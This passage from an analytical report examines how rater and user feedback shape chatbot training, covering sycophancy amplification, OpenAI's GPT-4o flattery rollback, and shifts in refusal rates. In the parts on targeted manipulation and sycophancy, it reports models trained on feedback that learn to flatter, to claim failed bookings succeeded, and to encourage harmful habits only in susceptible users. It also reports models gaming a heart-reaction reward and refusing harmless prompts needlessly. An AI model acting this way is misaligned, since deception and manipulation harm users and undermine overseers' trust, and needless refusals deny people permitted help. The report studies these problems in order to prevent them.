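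A vendor also changes the data when it removes raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. In the 2020 summarisation work, dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. A lab therefore needs to know which raters its vendor has removed and why.

### Fatigue and distress

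Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under lasting strain could come to prefer answers that comfort the user first and leave practical advice for later. The strain could carry over from other work, for instance when someone labels violent material in the morning and compares chatbot answers in the afternoon. It could also come from the comparisons themselves, when the prompts are about abuse or self-harm.

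Their September 2026 paper sets out a hypothesis and a way to test it, but reports no new data on raters. The evidence it cites of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

The pilot study it plans would test whether software can reliably measure features such as how early an answer comforts the user. The study would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from each of three successive versions of an openly available model. This wouldn't settle the matter either, because even if later versions turned out to be more comforting, the cause could be different training data or the company's own design choices.

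The most direct test needs records that only labs and vendors have. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for comforting answers should grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Raters who see more of it may also get different questions, so a vendor would have to separate the effect of the material from the effect of the questions. It could give every rater some identical, neutral comparisons at random points in the day, which would also reveal ordinary fatigue. If choices on these stayed the same after long shifts and after distressing tasks, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

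### Raters who ask a chatbot

Data companies sell human judgement, so they strictly forbid raters to use AI, but some raters use it anyway. When the retail expert's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded artificial and, if so, to make it sound more human.

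Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and, according to internal documents, audit them for this. These reports show that the practice exists, but not how common it is, because vendors can count only the people they catch.

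The usual quality checks may miss a rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot. In *TaP*, language models agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, and sometimes as much as 90%, which is at least as often as the humans agreed with each other. Different language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. If other tasks are similar, one rater using a chatbot will look normal, and two will look unusually reliable. A vendor that rewards agreement could favour them.

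Labs also use AI-generated labels on purpose, so these aren't necessarily bad data. But when raters use AI secretly, the lab mistakes the resulting labels for independent human evidence. Suppose a chatbot tends to rate long answers higher, and a fifth of the raters rely on it. The dataset will then include the chatbot's bias as a human preference. If the lab checks an AI judge built on the same model against these raters, the judge will seem more accurate than it is, because some of the raters' labels came from that model.

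### Spam at Scale AI

The worst documented case is Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, people who were supposed to be experts submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

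A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager also recalled that another team at Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's project, and they filled every task with spam. Many spammers were paid, and some whom Scale had caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

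Scale's spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed clear safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents show what entered Scale's system, while the company was describing the data it delivered. Only the delivered data could show how much spam got through, and neither Scale nor Google has released it.

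Spam from random clicks mainly adds noise, whereas text or choices from ChatGPT can push the data in one direction. Countermeasures can also introduce bias. Supervisors at Scale were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognise AI-written text, but such programs sometimes flag honest writers' work as AI-written. Internal memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would have excluded honest raters along with the spammers, and a lab that didn't know about it could have mistaken the change in labels for a change in what people prefer.

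## User ratings and how training enlarges their biases

A lab that learns from its users' reactions avoids misread guidelines and spam from annotation vendors, and the users know what they wanted. But most users never react, and those who do may like an answer for its tone or because it agrees with them. Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong tendency in the model.

| Reaction | What it may tell the lab | How it can mislead |
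|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user liked something | It may be the tone, or a polite goodbye |
| Thumbs-down | Something probably went wrong | The model may have been right to refuse |
| Rewritten question | The first answer missed the point | The first question may have been unclear |
| Complaint or correction | What went wrong | The user may be mistaken |
| Abandoned chat | Very little | The user may have found the answer or given up |

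### Who reacts, and how often

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one at the end of a conversation. Meta presumably learns much less from hearts about questions on medicine or tax.

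Users who click may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 6% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 users, 16 click thumbs-up and 12 click thumbs-down, so only 57% of the clicks are positive. A change in who clicks could move that figure even if the answers stayed the same.

Users reveal more in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. About 17% of the messages criticised the previous answer, 1% praised it and 82% did neither. Most of that 82% were new, unrelated requests.

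Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations themselves for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and found much more feedback. More than half of the users' later messages contained some, and nearly all of it was negative. They counted rephrased questions and requests for missing details as feedback, while Peng's team probably often treated these as neutral. About two thirds of their conversations also came from a set in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback, so the true rate is likely lower.

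Counting such messages automatically is difficult. When Liu, Zhang and Choi gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models may do better, but a lab should check a sample by hand before trusting its counts.

### What the reactions are worth for training

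Users' reactions can replace raters' comparisons surprisingly well. Peng and colleagues turned WildChat users' replies into 186,000 satisfaction labels and trained reward models on them. On a benchmark that tests whether a polished style can hide a wrong answer, the larger model scored 69.7%, while eight conventional reward models scored between 42% and 63%. On a more general benchmark, it did worse than seven of the eight. With the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users gave better results, an advantage that a vendor's small pool of raters can't easily match.

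Results from training chatbots are mixed. Peng and colleagues trained a chatbot with their reward model, and the chatbot improved at mathematics, following instructions and creative writing. Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success training two small open models directly towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, one model got worse. The other improved with WildChat data but barely changed with data from a second collection.

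They also used the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote the criticised answers, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and the small models trained on the rewrites. With WildChat data, showing the stronger model the complaints raised the small models' scores on short, simple questions but lowered them on the difficult requests. One possible reason is that the small models learned to guess at unspoken wishes when they should have followed clear instructions.

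Refusals cause particular trouble because users also complain about correct ones. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and correct 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the smaller reward model learned to favour answering almost everything. Its score for preferring a refusal to a dangerous answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its score for preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

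The size of this effect is uncertain, because the first score also fell to 68.3% when the team left out some extra positive labels unrelated to refusals. Still, a few hundred labels seem to matter a great deal. In the painkiller example, the woman who wanted to know about ordinary doses and a man who wanted help with an overdose would both click thumbs-down on a refusal, so a lab that trains on the clicks alone can't tell them apart.

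### From a small lean to a large one

Suppose a user wrongly believes she can take a second dose after an hour. The model can agree with her or correct her. Suppose also that when people compare two equally well-written answers, 55% of the time they prefer the one that agrees with her.

The reward model learns this preference first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference means the agreeing answer scores about 0.2 points higher, since $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If agreement also tends to win on other subjects, the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, including on questions that nobody rated.

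Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal version of this step. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.) Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is its score and $k$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two kinds of answer, this becomes

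$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{k \times \text{lead}}$$

The table shows how often the model agrees with the mistaken user after training.

| Agreement before training | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

In the first row, weak training reproduces people's preference exactly. At $k = 5$, a lean of 5 percentage points in the labels becomes 23 points in the model's behaviour, 4.6 times as large. In the bottom row, the model almost always corrects the user to begin with, and training changes its behaviour much less.

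Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If answers that agree with the user always score higher, by however small a margin, and nothing else separates the candidates, a model that agrees 20% of the time will have an agreeing answer selected 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16.

The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If people preferred the correction 55% of the time, training at $k = 5$ would lower agreement from 50% to 27%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training pressure is weak, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether answers that agree with the user or answers that correct them score higher on average.

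Counting wins in the labels can be misleading, because strong preferences move the scores more than weak ones. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, people prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, by 55% to 45%. In the tenth, where agreeing would be obviously dangerous, they prefer the correction by 95% to 5%. The average score then favours correction. When training optimises hard for the score, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the result again.

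### How far real reward models lean

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

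The bias toward agreement may be worse in users' ratings than in raters' labels. People sometimes prefer agreement because it seems kinder, but they also like answers that match their own beliefs. A user who rates her own conversation judges the answer with the same mistaken beliefs she had when she asked the question, which a separate rater may not share. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, but they haven't tested this.

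Other shortcuts can be stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reward models on pairs of answers written to differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on average. Coin flips would disagree in 50%, and the models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness.

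Jargon is an example of a small bias that grew. In a sample of the labels used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. On the test pairs, the reward models preferred jargon much more often than people did. When the researchers added training examples in which answers with jargon lost, disagreement on jargon fell by 17 percentage points, which suggests that the labels were at least partly responsible for the models' preference.

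For flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Their mistakes went in both directions, which is closer to noise than to bias. Adding examples in which the flattering answer lost made the disagreement slightly worse. The chatbots that the researchers used as judges were much more biased, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A lab that replaces its raters with such a judge could therefore make flattery worse.

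### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues measured this kind of amplification with real users. They trained a reward model to predict which messages users would give a heart and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
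| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, probably because people leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations. The reward model learned the association, and training then made goodbyes almost four times as common. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

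Anyone who checked only the number of hearts would have approved the worst version. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues warn against using it alone to decide on releases.

### Why this isn't the bullwhip effect

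When training enlarges a bias in user ratings, it shifts the model's average behaviour. The bullwhip effect instead makes orders swing more widely than sales, while over time a shop still orders about as many packs of nappies as it sells. The model in the example could agree with mistaken users 73% of the time every week, and an auditor who calculated only a variance ratio would find nothing wrong.

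Shorter lead times and steadier orders can reduce swings, but they would only bring a biased signal to the training team sooner. To find which stage added a bias toward agreeing with users, an auditor can take questions that contain a user's mistake and compare how often people prefer the answer that agrees with the mistake, how often the reward model scores that answer higher, and how often the model itself agrees before and after training.

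The effect of a constant bias can also build up over several updates. If the next round of training starts from the model that already agrees 73% of the time, and the labels and the strength of training stay the same, agreement rises to 88%. Each update might look like a modest change from the previous model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, three days later, it wrote that the update had included a reward based on users' clicks, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

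An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the clicks add 2. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the clicks have 10%, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.7 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

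The tests before launch mostly looked good. Automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. However, the user trial relied partly on clicks, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. Flattering answers could do well in both, so the trial wasn't an independent check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody flagged it specifically during the hands-on tests, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on good figures from users over a vague feeling among a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call".

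The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

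Users' reactions therefore probably helped cause the problem, and they also helped reveal it. OpenAI didn't say whether clicks or written complaints were more useful in those first days, but users could only explain that the chatbot was too flattering in a written complaint. The company could also act within days because it had an older model ready and didn't need to train a new one.

### Models that target susceptible users

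Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the problem could become much worse. They ran conversations between a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. Other language models simulated the users and rated the answers. The researchers then trained the model to favour highly rated answers and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

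In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging the behavior, so it learned to do that.

The researchers then made the users more realistic by having only 2% of them reward encouragement of harmful habits, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from details in the conversation. It encouraged the susceptible users' harmful habits and gave everyone else normal advice, so the harm didn't lower its ratings from the larger group.

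Such behaviour would be hard to find in a random sample. Suppose one conversation in 50 is about a personal problem and the model gives harmful advice to 2% of those users. Then one conversation in 2,500 contains harmful advice, and an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 67% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect it either, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

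The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs, improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking example, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of their trips.

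These experiments show that such targeting can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and no real users took part. Meta's later trial with real users produced much milder tricks, but it tracked overall averages and wasn't designed to detect a susceptible minority. The GPT-4o update affected users in general, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions targeting.

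### When harmed users are content or silent

Real users sometimes give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

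The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But those who had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written and later regretting it, gave ratings well below average. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users notice before they rate, but users who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false.

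This doesn't prove that users liked the conversations because they were risky. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases also seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

A chatbot's answer can put people other than the user at risk. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising a chatbot after they had talked it into answering a harmful request. Anyone the user goes on to harm never sees the conversation and can't rate it.

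A lab can't simply add users' ratings to its safety data. Meta's reward model for heart reactions sometimes penalised correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Even then, safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Peng and colleagues used a much larger model to check whether each refusal was justified, and this worked better, at least in tests of the reward model itself.

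A lab can estimate how much harm its ratings miss by having experts read a random sample of liked, disliked and unrated conversations. Suppose users have 100,000 conversations about medicine doses, of which they like 800, dislike 200 and leave 99,000 unrated. Pharmacists find dangerous advice in 2% of the liked conversations, 5% of the disliked ones and 1% of the unrated ones. That makes about 16, 10 and 990 dangerous conversations. A team that read only the disliked conversations would miss 99% of the cases, even though that group has the highest rate.

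## Delay, batches and overcorrection

A user's click reaches the lab within seconds, but a fix that needs new labels can take months. In the invented example, the painkiller complaint took 19 weeks to fix. Labs and vendors have published figures for only some parts of this delay.

| Part of the lead time | Public figure |
|---|---|
| Noticing a pattern | About three days for the flattering GPT-4o update; no typical figure |
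| Rewriting guidelines | None |
| Contracting | None for the negotiations; labs book scarce specialists weeks ahead |
| Training raters | The first weeks of a typical small contract |
| Collecting labels | About six weeks of weekly deliveries, including the training |
| Checking labels | None |
| Training the model | None for a commercial chatbot |
| Testing | None; OpenAI lists its tests but not how long they take |
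| Release | About a day for a change to ChatGPT |

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the price of a typical multi-batch contract at about $500,000. Buyers throw out much of the first batches while they are still working out what they want. If the first two of six weekly batches in such a contract are unusable, the first useful labels arrive in week three, and each useful batch costs $125,000 instead of about $83,000. Vendors also favour buyers with big budgets and well-known brands, so a small lab may wait longer for a contract.

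OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, presents an update that responded to complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.2 had come out in December, so OpenAI took less than three months to hear the complaints, change the model and release it. The company doesn't say whether raters supplied new labels. Collecting them would have taken longer than rewriting the model's instructions or changing the mix of existing data.

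### Waiting for the next batch

Weekly deliveries of labels date back to the early chatbots. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers retrained their models about once a week on new labels, and in 2023 Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches.

Work that arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between batches. Suppose the product team holds a planning meeting every four weeks, the vendor delivers labels every week and the lab releases a model every ten weeks, roughly the pace of OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates. The average waits are 2 weeks, half a week and 5 weeks, or 7.5 weeks in total, even if the work itself takes no time. Releasing models twice as often would save two and a half weeks, while delivering labels twice as often would save only about two days.

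Large batches also commit the lab to a correction before it can see any results. If the new guidelines overcorrect and the vendor delivers 5,000 labels in one lot, the problem affects all of them. If the vendor delivers about 800 a week, someone who reads the first lot can still change the guidelines' wording for the rest.

### How a delayed fix overshoots

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 percentage points more medical questions than it should. With each release, the lab removes a fraction $k$ of the gap it has measured. (This $k$ is unrelated to the training pressure in the sycophancy formula.) If $k$ is 0.5 and the measurement is up to date, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

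Now suppose the lab works from a measurement that is $d$ releases old. If $x_n$ is the gap at release $n$, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - k\,x_{n-d}$$

With $k = 0.5$, $d = 2$ and a gap that had long been 10, the gap at successive releases is

$$10,\ 5,\ 0,\ -5,\ -7.5,\ -7.5,\ -5,\ -1.25,\ 2.5$$

The model reaches the target at the third figure, but the lab is still responding to the old gap of 10, so it removes another 5 points. The model now answers questions it should refuse, and two more releases pass before the lab starts to reverse the correction. The model settles slowly, with later swings peaking at about 5.6 and −4.1.

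With a large enough $k$, the swings never die out. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits Levin and colleagues and Kuruklis with the exact condition for stability:

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

Avoiding overshoot altogether requires a much smaller $k$. The gap can shrink by a constant ratio $r$ without changing sign only if $k = r^d(1-r)$, which is at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$.

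| Age of the measurement in releases ($d$) | Swings die out if $k$ is below | No overshoot if $k$ is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Releasing more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a fix takes 20 weeks from measurement to release and the lab releases every ten weeks, $d$ is 1 and the stability limit is 1. If the lab releases every five weeks but each fix still takes 20 weeks, $d$ rises to 3 and the limit falls to 0.45, so the lab has to make smaller corrections each time.

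### Smaller corrections, or counting fixes under way

The slower the feedback, the smaller each correction should be, unless the lab subtracts the expected effect of fixes that don't yet show in its data. In the example, the data still show a gap of 10 when the lab prepares the second fix, but the lab knows the first fix should have removed 5. If it treats the gap as 5 and removes 2.5, the gap shrinks as smoothly as it would without a delay.

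Counting pending fixes is the same as counting the beer on order in Sterman's game. If a lab counted only about a third of its pending fixes, as the average player did with beer, it would overshoot to about −3.8 in this example, compared with −7.5 if it ignored them.

Counting fixes works only if the lab can predict their effects. If each fix turns out twice as strong as expected, the gap still swings to −7.5. An auditor can ask whether the people who write new guidelines have a list of earlier fixes that users haven't seen yet, with the expected size of each. If they don't, smaller corrections are safer.

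Good tests shorten the delay because they show the new model's gap before release. Overcorrection is therefore more likely in qualities that tests miss. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.3 announcement that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks.

### From a flattering GPT-4o to a cold GPT-5

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in late April 2025. Its next major model, GPT-5, came out on 7 August, and many users made the opposite complaint, that it was cold. On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and reporting no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. The change took up to a day to reach everyone.

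In March 2026 OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, so GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In June the company adjusted the tone again, making GPT-5.5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, more conversational, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026).

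This back-and-forth resembles the delayed-correction model. The April rollback came more than three months before GPT-5, so if staff were still correcting GPT-5 for the April complaints, they may have been fixing a problem that the rollback had partly solved. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't said that it happened.

The available measurement doesn't show an overshoot, either. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Some sycophancy remained, so by this measure GPT-5 hadn't gone past the target. Warmth may be a separate quality, since a chatbot can correct someone's mistake warmly. Training against sycophancy could have removed warmth as a side effect, even without a delay. OpenAI published no measure of warmth that could show whether this happened.

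People may also have missed the old model more than they disliked the new one's tone. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior and the change "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). If users protest whenever a familiar model disappears, a protest is weak evidence that the new one overcorrected.

A change in policy could also explain part of the shift. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes a post of 10 August 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want AI to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users. GPT-5 may have been more reserved partly because OpenAI had changed how it wanted the model to behave.

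Finally, the complaints may come from different people. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone building a product on GPT-5 objected that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise. If one group wants more warmth and another wants less, every adjustment will produce complaints from one side. The delayed-correction model doesn't fit this case because it assumes a single target, whereas letting people choose the tone allows for several. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that Altman promised this choice in August 2025. By March 2026, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth in the settings.

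A clearer case of overcorrection, involving a single behaviour, comes from December 2026. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often. Users then complained that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked, and the company admitted that it had overcorrected, according to *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026). A slow feedback path is an unlikely cause, because an instruction needs no new labels. The instruction may have been too strong, since a $k$ above 1 overshoots even without delay. Or a newer model may have followed it more strictly than the model for which OpenAI wrote it.

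### Do refusals swing too?

Refusals are easier to measure than warmth. To show a swing, a study would have to test at least three versions of a model on the same prompts and find that the refusal rate goes past the target and then moves back toward it. The published comparisons don't meet this standard.

Most of them cover only two generations or give conflicting results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), by three researchers at the labelling vendor Appen, tested two generations of four model families on 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, as one would expect if their makers had pushed hard against needless refusals. Alibaba's Qwen refused more often and gave fewer harmful answers. Mistral's Pixtral gave fewer harmful answers while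 refusing slightly less, so a lab can sometimes reduce both.

Studies disagree on whether needless refusals rose or fell between generations of Meta's Llama models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups, and found that needless refusals fell to almost zero between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but rose between Google's Gemma and Gemma 2. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and found that needless refusals rose from 6.62% in a Llama 2 model to 8.61% in a Llama 3.1 model. The results probably differ because the prompts did. The second study also found that refusal behaviour differs less between generations of a model family than between families, which fits a stable company policy better than repeated overcorrection.

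In a rare comparison of successive versions, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on 141 prompts about protein design, some harmless and some about dangerous toxins or pathogens. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts and answered none that the earlier versions had refused. It didn't get better at catching the dangerous ones, and the difference between its refusal rates for dangerous and harmless prompts shrank by 65%. The overall refusal rate stayed level and then rose, so this is a shift towards caution rather than a swing back and forth.

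The model may not have caused that shift. Weidener and colleagues found the same stated reason in 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals and concluded that the refusals probably came from the service around the model, not from its training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later test that measured the two separately. On harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter accounted for nearly three quarters of these needless refusals. An auditor should count the filter's refusals separately, because a company can adjust a filter without ordering labels.

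Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. In the same study, a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and Opus 5's at 7.0%. A judge who assessed the whole answers would have reported 20.9% and 11.5%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in a conversational tone. A lab that changed its counting method between two releases could easily record a large change in refusals when the model's behavior had not changed.

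OpenAI's GPT-5.3 announcement describes a correction for excessive caution but not its size. Asked to calculate the path of an arrow over a very long distance, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and the arrow's speed. OpenAI reported that, with web search, factual errors fell by 22.5% on conversations users had flagged, but it gave no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the correction went too far.

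### When labels go stale

Delay also makes the labels less useful. Raters compare answers the lab has already sampled from the model, and by the time the labels reach the training team, the model may write quite different ones.

Suppose the old model answers medical questions directly 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. For each of 5,000 questions, the vendor's raters compare two of its answers, sampled at random. About 4,050 of the comparisons are between two refusals, 900 are between a refusal and a direct answer, and only 50 are between two direct answers. Meanwhile, another fix makes the model answer directly 90% of the time. The lab now needs to know which direct answers are best, and only those 50 comparisons address that.

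Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this misleads training. A reward model can't match people's preferences perfectly on every kind of answer, so it fits them best on the kinds that people labeled. As training changes the chatbot's answers, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. Collecting more comparisons of the old answers doesn't fix this.

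Their remedy is to give each old comparison of answers $A$ and $B$ a weight that reflects how likely the new model is to write them:

$$w = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)\,P_{\text{new}}(B)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)\,P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

In the example, a comparison of two direct answers gets a weight of $0.9^2/0.1^2 = 81$. The mix of labels now matches the new model, but 50 of them carry 81% of the weight, and by the standard formula for weighted samples all 5,000 are worth only about 76 new ones. Weighting works better when the model has changed less. In tests on summaries and chatbot replies, Ackermann and colleagues got better results with weighting than with standard training, without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) presents another method that adapts the reward model using unlabelled answers from the current chatbot. The method sped up training in a test of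 whether a model refused and complied when it should.

For Llama 2, Meta collected new labels on the latest version's answers before each round of training. That keeps the labels current, but every round has to go through the vendor again.

Labels on another model's answers can work better than labels on a model's own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base, an untuned model, on answers from a much stronger model, which worked better than training it on its own answers. Llama and Gemma models that already followed instructions did better with their own answers. A lab updating a finished chatbot is closer to the second case.

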